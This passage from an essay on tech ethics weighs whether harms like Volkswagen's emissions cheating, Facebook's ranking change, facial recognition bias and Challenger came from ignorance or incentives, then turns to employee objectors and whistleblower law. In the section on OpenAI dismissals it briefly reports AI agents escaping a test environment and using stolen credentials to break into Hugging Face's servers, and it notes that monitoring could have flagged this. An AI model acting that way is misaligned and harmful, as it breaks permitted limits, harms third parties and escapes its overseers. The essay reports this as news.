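In 2019, journalists reported that AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company in which Microsoft had invested, supported surveillance in the West Bank. Microsoft said AnyVision met its ethical principles. Former AnyVision employees said it did not, according to Green.

Microsoft then commissioned an audit led by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general. In March 2020 the auditors reported that the technology did not power a mass surveillance programme in the West Bank, but that Israel used it at border checkpoints. Microsoft still sold its stake, explaining that a minority investor cannot supervise sensitive technology closely enough. It also said it would stop making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition. The principles had some effect, but they did not prevent the investment, and Microsoft might have kept its stake if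 journalists had not investigated.

In 2018, after employees protested against its military drone contract, Google promised in its principles not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, pointed to global competition over AI and wrote that democracies should lead its development. They also wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Outsiders will find these commitments harder to check than a promise not to build weapons.

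The AI company Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause work on more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while less careful competitors continued, the world could end up less safe.

The incentives view would predict both changes, since keeping the promises had become more expensive. But the companies' argument about competition could be correct. If one of ten competing laboratories stops for a year, the other nine may reach the same point almost as soon, and the careful one will have less influence over what happens next. This is a good argument against pausing alone, but it doesn't apply to a promise to pause if the other nine do, or to a law that makes all ten pause. One way to judge a company that gives this reason is to see whether it supports rules that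 would bind its competitors too.

These three cases can't show how often principles fail, because companies seldom announce the contracts they turned down.

### Grounds to refuse

The vignette experiments mostly tested what Rest calls judging, and participants had no manager to argue with. A code may also help with acting, because a developer who already thinks that cheating software is wrong may need a code to defend that opinion. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier work on business ethics that lists giving employees a reason to refuse to do something unethical as one benefit of a code. It is easier to tell a manager that company policy forbids a feature than to object on personal grounds.

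Researchers could test whether citing a code makes an objection more persuasive by giving managers a written objection from an imaginary engineer to a profitable feature. In half of the copies, the engineer would appeal to conscience, and in the other half to the company's code. If managers gave way more often when the engineer cited the code, codes would be useful even if reading them changed nobody's mind.

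Published principles can also help people outside the company. Journalists could ask Microsoft about AnyVision because Microsoft had said publicly what it would not do. A promise to users can have legal consequences, as Facebook found when a New Mexico jury decided it had deceived them. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A cautious lawyer would rather publish "we respect your privacy" than "we delete your location data after 30 days", but only the second would give an engineer clear grounds to refuse an order to keep the data.

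## What produced the harm in well-documented cases

Claim (b), that a lack of ethics training, concern or principles caused the harm, is about the past, so experiments with courses and codes can test it only indirectly. The records of particular cases are a better test. In each case it helps to ask who knew about the problem, who made the decision, what the same people would have done under different incentives, and what better-trained people would have done under the same incentives. Researchers can often answer the first two questions from internal documents. The last two are hypothetical, though a later change in the rules sometimes gives a clue.

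### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, the company accepted a detailed account of what its employees had done.

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, were about to take effect. Their supervisors realised that they could not build an engine that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers. They chose to cheat the official test, in which a car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. The engineers wrote software that turned the emissions controls up when it recognised this pattern and down again on the road, where the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount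 of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen engineers objected from the start. In May 2006 one warned colleagues by email that a function they were borrowing from Audi was pure test-cheating and that they could not use it in that form in the American cars. That autumn lower-level engineers, backed by their supervisors, took their objections to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting in November the department head decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. Eleven months later the next department head led another contentious meeting and also let the project continue.

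By 2012 some cars were breaking down, apparently because they stayed in test mode on the road and strained their exhaust systems. Engineers showed two senior supervisors a document explaining this, and each supervisor told them to destroy it. The engineers then improved the cheating software by having it use the angle of the steering wheel to detect tests, since the wheel is never turned when a car is tested on rollers. Some of them were again uneasy and asked their superiors to decide, and in April 2013 a supervisor approved the change.

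In 2014 Volkswagen learned that researchers at West Virginia University had measured its cars' emissions on the road at up to about 40 times the limit. For more than a year its staff gave regulators false explanations. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. By then American buyers had about 585,000 cars with software that did this. *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (Barrett et al., 2015) estimated that the extra pollution from most of these cars would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States.

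Better training in ethical reasoning would probably not have stopped what happened at Volkswagen. The engineers who objected had noticed the problem, judged it correctly, and told someone with the power to stop it. It might have helped if more of them had refused to write the software, or if one had gone to the regulators nine years earlier, but their not doing so was a failure of motivation and nerve, which come later in Rest's model. In the vignette experiment with the ACM code, 40% of professionals said they would write similar software, so Volkswagen could probably have replaced the engineers who refused.

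A manager who responds to a fraud by telling people not to get caught does seem to lack principles, as a defender of the deficit diagnosis could argue. But anyone who gives that instruction already knows that the conduct is forbidden, so it is hard to see what an ethics course would have added.

Incentives explain more of Volkswagen's emissions cheating than a lack of ethics training does. Selling diesels in America was an important goal for the company, and a test that follows a published pattern is easy to cheat. Earlier penalties had also been small. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines paid $83.4 million in civil penalties over similar devices for cheating emissions tests. Volkswagen's fine, civil penalty and payments to customers and a clean-up fund came to about $15.3 billion, or roughly $26,000 for every affected car. Cheating was therefore a terrible decision even for the company,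 and it made sense only to people who expected to escape detection or to pay less.

A later change in EU rules came close to testing how carmakers behave under different incentives. Many manufacturers' diesels had polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, although not all used illegal software. From 2017 the EU also required new models to pass a road test, and the diesels that passed emitted much less in ordinary driving. Technology had also improved, but nobody attributes the reduction to engineers becoming more ethical.

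The plea agreement does not settle what Volkswagen's Management Board knew, because it is a negotiated document and the supervisors it describes all ranked below the board. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* lists several individuals who were also charged, including the engineer James Liang, who pleaded guilty and received a 40-month sentence. In 2025 a German court convicted four former managers of fraud, but their appeals are pending. The last major trial opened in November 2026 against six former managers and employees accused of knowing about the software and failing to stop sales, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre*. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028.

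### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said this would be better for users' well-being. The company also had a commercial reason. People had been commenting and sharing less, and the new system soon helped with that, according to internal documents described in a CNN report on KEYT's website.

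The system gave points for each kind of interaction, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article included in the record of a House hearing (U.S. Congress, 2021). A like was worth one point, a plain reshare or a reaction such as the angry face was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. In an invented example, a photograph of a friend's garden gets 40 likes and two substantial comments, for a total of 100 points. A post accusing the mayor of corruption gets 10 likes, 20 angry faces and 15 substantial comments from people quarrelling, for a total of 560, so the system would favour it even if nobody wanted to promote angry posts.

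Outsiders noticed the effects of the changes within months. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a divisive post about race had done well while articles about self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. Peretti was not neutral, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers. But political parties in Europe also told Facebook that they were posting more attacks because these now spread further, and Facebook's own researchers wrote that the changes were making the feed "an angrier place", as CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) recounts.

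Facebook staff had found that false and hostile material was unusually common among posts that passed through long chains of resharing. One proposed fix was to stop boosting posts that the system predicted would spread this way. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. In April 2020 an executive proposed extending the change, but according to the executive's own note of the meeting, Zuckerberg was unwilling to do so if it would materially reduce the interactions that the system counted.

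The other fix was to stop giving points for the angry face. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook did this in September 2020, after staff had raised concerns about the angry face for years. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and they were as active as before. Facebook therefore accepted the fix that didn't reduce activity and resisted the one that might have, as the incentives view predicts. Two fixes are not many, though, and Facebook took years to make even this one, which suggests that managers also misjudged how it would affect activity.

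Facebook has denied that the change did much damage. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) provides some experimental support for this. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give thousands of users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users saw less uncivil content and spent much less time on Facebook, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. However, the experiment changed what individuals saw, not what parties and publishers chose to post, so it could not detect any harm the algorithm change caused by influencing what parties did.

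Ignorance plausibly explains what went wrong when Facebook launched the ranking change. A better-trained team might have asked which posts attract long arguments, and tested for anger before launch. By 2019 the company's researchers had answered that question. After that, the outcome depended on what the company was willing to give up. Most of the documents come from Frances Haugen, a former employee who copied them while looking for evidence of harm, so they may leave out occasions when Facebook gave something up to fix a problem.

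### The 2026 trials over addictive design

Courts have since examined whether Meta and other companies knowingly designed their products to be hard to stop using. In March 2026, juries in two states found against Meta on consecutive days. In the New Mexico case, which concerned children's safety, the state accused Meta of hiding what it knew about addiction and other harms, and the verdict carried penalties of up to $375 million, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. This case was separate from the New Mexico trial over Cambridge Analytica.

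A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive, and awarded $6 million. The jurors did not find Zuckerberg's testimony credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

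The Los Angeles case was about negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable company would have taken. This is close to the version of claim (b) worth arguing about, that technologists fell short of what one could ordinarily expect of them. But a company can be negligent either because it did not look for a danger or because it found one and carried on. Only the first would support the view that the problem was a lack of awareness.

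Meta had studied Instagram's effects on teenagers. In one internal study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. When the company published the slides in 2021, it pointed out that body image was the exception among the 12 problems studied, and that on the other 11, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Even so, its researchers had at least given managers a reason to investigate further.

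Twenty-nine states made what Meta knew central to their case against the company, which went to trial in Oakland in August. They alleged that Meta had designed its apps to keep children hooked despite what its own researchers had told it (Bansal, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, 2026). They also accused the head of Instagram of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that nudged children to close the app, even though few teenagers used it (OPB, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*, 2026). If that is right, somebody at Instagram had noticed the problem and designed a remedy, but the remedy brought the company good publicity without much reducing the time teenagers spent on the app.

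The case settled in the trial's second week, so the court never ruled on these allegations, and Meta denied all wrongdoing. Under the settlement, Meta must cut teenagers off after two hours a day on its apps, lock them out overnight and hide like counts by default, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies agree to similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026).

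The money is a weak incentive, since the full sum is about $1.7 billion a year and Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion. Rossini (2026), in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, also calls the deal an attempt to restrict TikTok and YouTube. Meta agreed to pay more if its rivals had to follow similar rules, so it evidently thought that restraint would cost it less if they were bound too. The executive who complained to Metcalf and colleagues about voluntary rules made the same point. The two-hour limit should show fairly soon what the same engineers build when they no longer gain from keeping a teenager on the app for a third hour.

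These cases are better evidence about what Meta knew than about how much harm its designs did. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the verdicts rest on an idea, social media addiction, that experts reject. It also objects that the plaintiffs relabelled editorial decisions about users' posts as product defects to get around the American law that protects websites from liability for those posts. The Los Angeles verdict concerned one woman, and an appeal court may still reverse it.

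### Facial recognition error rates

The best case for blaming a lack of ethics training and principles began when Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that a face-detection program did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later tested three commercial programs that classify the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. *Gender Shades* (2018) reports the results.

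In two widely used collections of test photographs, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. To test the three gender-classification programs fairly, Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by skin type and gender. The programs misclassified the gender of at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

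Developers who look only at the overall error rate could easily miss a high error rate in a small group. Suppose a program errs on 1% of faces from a group that makes up 95% of a test, and on 35% of faces from the group that makes up the other 5%. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 35%, or 2.7%, which looks excellent. The companies gained nothing from their programs' errors, and nobody has produced an email showing that a manager decided to keep them.

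Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

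All three original companies released new versions within about seven months. They kept the same business model and largely the same engineers, so the error rates could have been much lower earlier if someone had checked them. A developer trained to ask whom a product might fail could have checked them before launch. This is strong evidence that inattention caused the harm.

Some of the improvement may have been specific to the test, since the companies knew what kind of photographs the auditors used. The companies also learned of their errors and were publicly embarrassed at the same time, so either could have caused the improvement. Amazon and Kairos could read about *Gender Shades* in the newspapers and check their own programs, but six months later both still misclassified more than a fifth of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. General knowledge of the problem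 therefore seems not to have been enough, and companies seem to have acted fastest when they were publicly named. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos before, so they may have improved from an even worse start.

Klare and colleagues had already found in *Face Recognition Performance: Role of Demographic Information* (2012) that commercial face-matching programs were less accurate on women, Black people and young adults. Companies that sold such programs could have followed this research, and customers could have asked for error rates by group. Neither seems to have happened much, so the inattention was partly due to a lack of demand from buyers.

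The accuracy of face recognition also seems to depend on which faces developers have available. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 face-matching algorithms for the American standards agency NIST. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different Asian or Black people than two different white people. But algorithms developed in Asia did not show the large gap between Asian and white faces. Their developers probably had more Asian faces in their data, and would have noticed quickly if the product had failed on their colleagues, which is a more plausible explanation than more ethics training.

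Green's point that some groups are excluded from technology design therefore fits this case about as well as the view that developers lacked ethics training and principles. An ethics course would have to make developers check for failures that they would never experience themselves. That is possible, and quicker than most remedies, because the check takes an afternoon once somebody has the photographs.

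Critics also objected that facial recognition could help the police track people, even if it recognised everyone equally well. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police. By then, engineers at two of the audited companies had mostly fixed the error rates, but only outside pressure made the companies reconsider the sales.

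### The Challenger launch

Scholars of engineering failure used to look for someone who knew about a danger and ignored it, as Volkswagen's managers did. Diane Vaughan changed this with *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the study that Lynch and Kline want engineering teachers to use. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed on a very cold morning. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had recommended against launching. NASA managers challenged their data, and the company's managers overruled the engineers.

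Vaughan found that managers had followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Since 1981 engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals on some flights. Each time they analysed the damage, found a reason to think it was tolerable and recorded it as an acceptable risk. Damage that was only a little worse then looked normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Money and deadlines contributed by shaping what everyone regarded as reasonable evidence, long before the final argument.

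On this account, people can be conscientious and informed and still be wrong. An outsider who looked at five years of damage at once might have seen the trend, and a course could teach engineers to review damage that way. But knowing the story of Challenger evidently was not enough to make people at NASA see the same pattern in a different kind of damage. By 2003, Challenger was one of the most widely taught cases in engineering ethics, and everybody at NASA knew the story. That year NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven people after it had come to treat damage from falling foam as routine.

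### What predicts unethical choices at work

Statistics can show whether character or circumstances matter more across many decisions. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined 136 studies. In the title, the apples are individuals, the cases are the moral issues they face, and the barrels are the organisations they work in.

Unethical choices were related to the person, the act and the organisation. Moral development, which is roughly how well someone reasons about moral problems, had a correlation of about −0.16 with unethical choices. Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others for one's own ends, had a correlation of about 0.27. People made fewer unethical choices when the harm was serious and likely, and when others agreed that the act was wrong. They made more in organisations where they thought everyone looked out for themselves.

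These correlations are modest. If half of all employees made an unethical choice, a correlation of −0.16 would mean that roughly 42% of the better moral reasoners did so, compared with 58% of the worse ones. That correlation accounts for under 3% of the variation between people, less than the 10 to 15% that Pappas and Berne report for moral judgement and behaviour.

The results for codes of conduct match those from the experiments with the ACM code. Having a code made no detectable difference to employees' behaviour once the researchers accounted for other features of the organisation, but employees in organisations that enforced their code behaved better.

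The correlations in the analysis cannot show whether the organisation matters more than the individuals in it. Many of the studies asked people what they would do in imaginary situations. The same person often described both the organisation and their own conduct, and people who cheat have a reason to say that their colleagues do too.

A correlation also can only pick up the effect of things that differ between the people in a study. Suppose a company judges 100 engineers by a target for how long users stay on its app, and 30 of them, mostly the more Machiavellian ones, build features that trick people into staying. A survey of these engineers would show that personality predicts who builds the features, but it would show no effect of the target, because all 100 have the same one. Yet if the company dropped the target, perhaps none of the 30 would build them. Kish-Gephart and colleagues had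 no measure of pay or sales targets, which critics such as Green and Vardi mainly blame, and they did not examine ethics courses.

### Comparing the cases by type of harm

The cases differ less in how ethical the people were than in who gained from the harm and when they found out about it.

| Type of harm | Case | When did those in charge know? | Same people, other incentives | Better-trained people, same incentives |
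|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault that benefits nobody | Facial recognition errors | Probably not before the audit | Would have checked sooner if buyers had asked | Could well have caught it before launch |
| A side effect of something profitable | Facebook's ranking change | Within about a year of launch | Would probably have accepted more of the fixes | Might have foreseen it, but would have struggled to reverse it |
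| A danger that came to seem normal | Challenger | Knew of the damage, but misjudged it | Might have paused flights to redesign the seals | Might have seen the trend |
| Deliberate deception | Volkswagen | Before the first sale | Would have had less reason to cheat if regulators had tested cars on the road | Would have objected, as the actual engineers did |

Claim (b) is most plausible in the first row and least plausible in the last. In the second row, as with infinite scroll, its plausibility depends on the date.

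The cause of a harm can also change over time. Amazon may not have known in 2017 that its program misclassified darker-skinned women. By early 2019, Raji and Buolamwini had published the error rates, and Amazon disputed their testing method. From then on, any explanation of the remaining errors had to consider the company's decisions as well as what it had failed to notice. Training is therefore most useful before a product launches, when questions can still change the design and employees' bonuses don't depend on the answers.

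Collections of famous scandals exaggerate how often people knew of the danger, so the share of rows attributed to ignorance, a quarter, is not a reliable estimate of how much harm ignorance causes. Courts and journalists obtain internal documents mainly when they suspect that somebody knew. A team that never thought of a danger leaves no email about it, and its product may go on failing people for years without a lawsuit. Buolamwini's case is well documented only because she happened to sit in front of the camera.

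## When employees with ethical objections meet their employers

Engineers at Volkswagen objected to the cheating software but failed to stop it, and some Facebook researchers failed to get the company's ranking system changed. Other employees have made their companies back down. If institutions cause much of the harm, someone has to change them, and employees are often the first to know what is wrong. In the best-known cases, objectors got furthest when the company had little to lose by giving way, or when someone outside the company could force it to act.

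### Protests at Google

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. After employees found out, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew it. Google then published its AI principles, which it weakened in 2025.

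The protesters were in a strong position. Machine learning engineers were scarce, and competitors would gladly have hired them. Google told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, less than a ten-thousandth of its annual revenue, although the figure anticipated in internal emails was as much as $250 million a year. The protesters changed Google's conduct but probably not the Pentagon's, since Maven continued with other contractors. In 2024 the US Army gave one of them, Palantir, a $480 million contract for a Maven system.

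A later protest at Google failed. In April 2024 employees occupied offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people, saying they had disrupted their colleagues' work, and kept the contract. Nimbus was worth far more than the $9 million contract in the earlier protest, fewer people took part, and a sit-in is easier to punish than a petition. Google had also laid off 12,000 people the year before, so its staff had less bargaining power. Two protests with at least four differences between them are too few to show which difference mattered most.

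Timnit Gebru, who had tested facial recognition programs with Joy Buolamwini, co-led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020 managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, or to take Google employees' names off it. She set conditions and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work.

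About 2,700 employees signed a letter of protest, nearly as many as had signed the Maven letter. Pichai apologised that the episode had led some staff to doubt their place at Google, but Gebru did not get her job back. In February 2021 Google also fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and said she had moved confidential files outside the company. The paper came out in March and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. Google had hired Gebru for her knowledge of ethics, so a lack of such knowledge can hardly explain what happened.

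### Frances Haugen's disclosures

By 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on misinformation at Facebook, no longer believed that the company would change from within. Before leaving she copied thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to the SEC, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*. She had several advantages that few employees have all at once. Federal law protected her reports to the SEC, and a non-profit organisation, Whistleblower Aid, provided lawyers. She told *The New York Times* that she could manage financially because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time.

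Facebook soon paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. In November 2021 a group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram, and the states' lawsuits led to the 2026 settlement that limits teenagers to two hours a day on Meta's apps. That took almost five years. The states might have sued without Haugen, but although they had the power to demand documents, they would not necessarily have known which ones to ask for. Haugen knew what the documents contained but could not make Facebook act on them.

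### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

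OpenAI said its investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports*, 2026). It later called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026).

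The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. According to Chan, Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' open letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three fear that their former colleagues are now less willing to disagree openly.

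Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives took up the case in a letter on 29 October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). People who leak secrets use disappearing messages, but so do many people who value their privacy. OpenAI did not say publicly what information it thought the three had shared, so outsiders cannot judge how sensitive it was.

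A company needs to keep some things secret, such as security weaknesses that attackers could exploit. One way to check whether the rule was the real reason for the firings is to look at how OpenAI treats others who break it. If a salesperson would get a warning for discussing sensitive matters with a customer in disappearing messages, firing three safety researchers for the same thing would look like retaliation. The lawmakers asked similar questions, including whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

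Their letter also cites a *New York Times* report that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that OpenAI has since run new monitoring software on a replay of the breach, and that the software flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. Better monitoring might therefore have prevented the breach.

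Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company, so this was the kind of harm that awareness should help prevent. If the letter's account is right, two people were aware of the danger and told the executives, who put the schedule first.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In another dispute in 2026, a company, Anthropic, objected to the demands of a customer, the Pentagon. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

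On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, 2026). In March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. No American company had ever received this designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, and two courts have reached opposite conclusions. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked Trump's order and a ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

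On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority thought Hegseth had reason to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, and it rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems for now. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018.

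Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. This counts against the simplest version of the incentives view, in which companies abandon principles that become expensive. Anthropic may not have expected a punishment that the government had never used on an American company, and a reputation for caution may attract other customers and staff. But it did not give way once the cost was clear. In the same month as its refusal, however, the same leadership dropped Anthropic's commitments to pause development unilaterally, which were also costly.

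Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Someone who shares both concerns could still think that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide how to use a weapon within the law. The company replies that American companies will risk punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

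In this case a company wanted restraints and the government punished it, whereas people who want law instead of ethics usually imagine the government restraining companies. Legislation would still have helped. If Congress prohibited using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, a contract for "any lawful use" would exclude it, and no supplier would have to risk its business by refusing.

### How typical these cases are

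| Case | What the objectors did | What happened to them | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Signed a petition, and some resigned | Most kept their jobs | Google left, and other contractors carried on |
| Timnit Gebru, 2020 | Resisted an order to withdraw research | She lost her job | The paper came out anyway |
| Frances Haugen, 2021 | Took documents to regulators, Congress and the press | She had already left | States investigated, and later won limits on teenagers' use |
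| OpenAI researchers, 2026 | Communicated with outside safety groups, in ways OpenAI disputes | They lost their jobs | Members of Congress demanded answers |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Refused a contract term | It lost military business | Its limits stayed, and courts disagreed about the punishment |

These cases are not a representative sample. Journalists rarely hear about an engineer who persuades a manager over lunch to drop a feature, or about one who raises a problem, gets no answer and forgets about it, so the table probably leaves out such cases.

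Collective Action in Tech, a volunteer project, keeps a public archive of protests, petitions, strikes and union campaigns by technology workers. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) classifies 150 documented actions and examines several successful campaigns. This collection is much broader than the table, and many of the actions concern pay and working conditions rather than what a product does to other people. But an archive of public actions misses private ones, and examining successful campaigns doesn't reveal how often campaigns succeed.

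There is better data on individuals who expose corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, more than the SEC did. Of the employees the researchers could identify, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

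In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where whistleblowers could not sue for a share of the recovered money. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim part of what it recovers, and the government pays for much of the country's healthcare. Healthcare workers may see more fraud than other employees, but a difference in ethics probably does not explain a gap this large. The gap suggests that many people in other industries also know about fraud and keep quiet because speaking up would ruin them. Some of the healthcare whistleblowers became rich, so the gap does not show that they acted from ethical motives.

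### What the law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Most of its whistleblower laws protect people who report specific kinds of illegal conduct. Haugen could go to the SEC because she alleged that Facebook had misled its investors. An engineer whose company tells investors the truth about a dangerous product has no such route, and the product itself may be legal.

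In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered little protection, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, says that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI workers from going to the government. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. In June 2026 he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

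California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has protected some safety staff since January 2026. The EU's general whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | People who know of securities violations | Violations such as misleading investors | Mainly the SEC |
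| California's SB 53 | Staff at frontier AI developers who handle the risk of serious incidents | A danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI workers | Security lapses, violations of law, or a "substantial and specific" danger | Regulators, Congress, managers |
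| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of many EU laws, now including the AI Act | The company or an authority, and in some cases the public |

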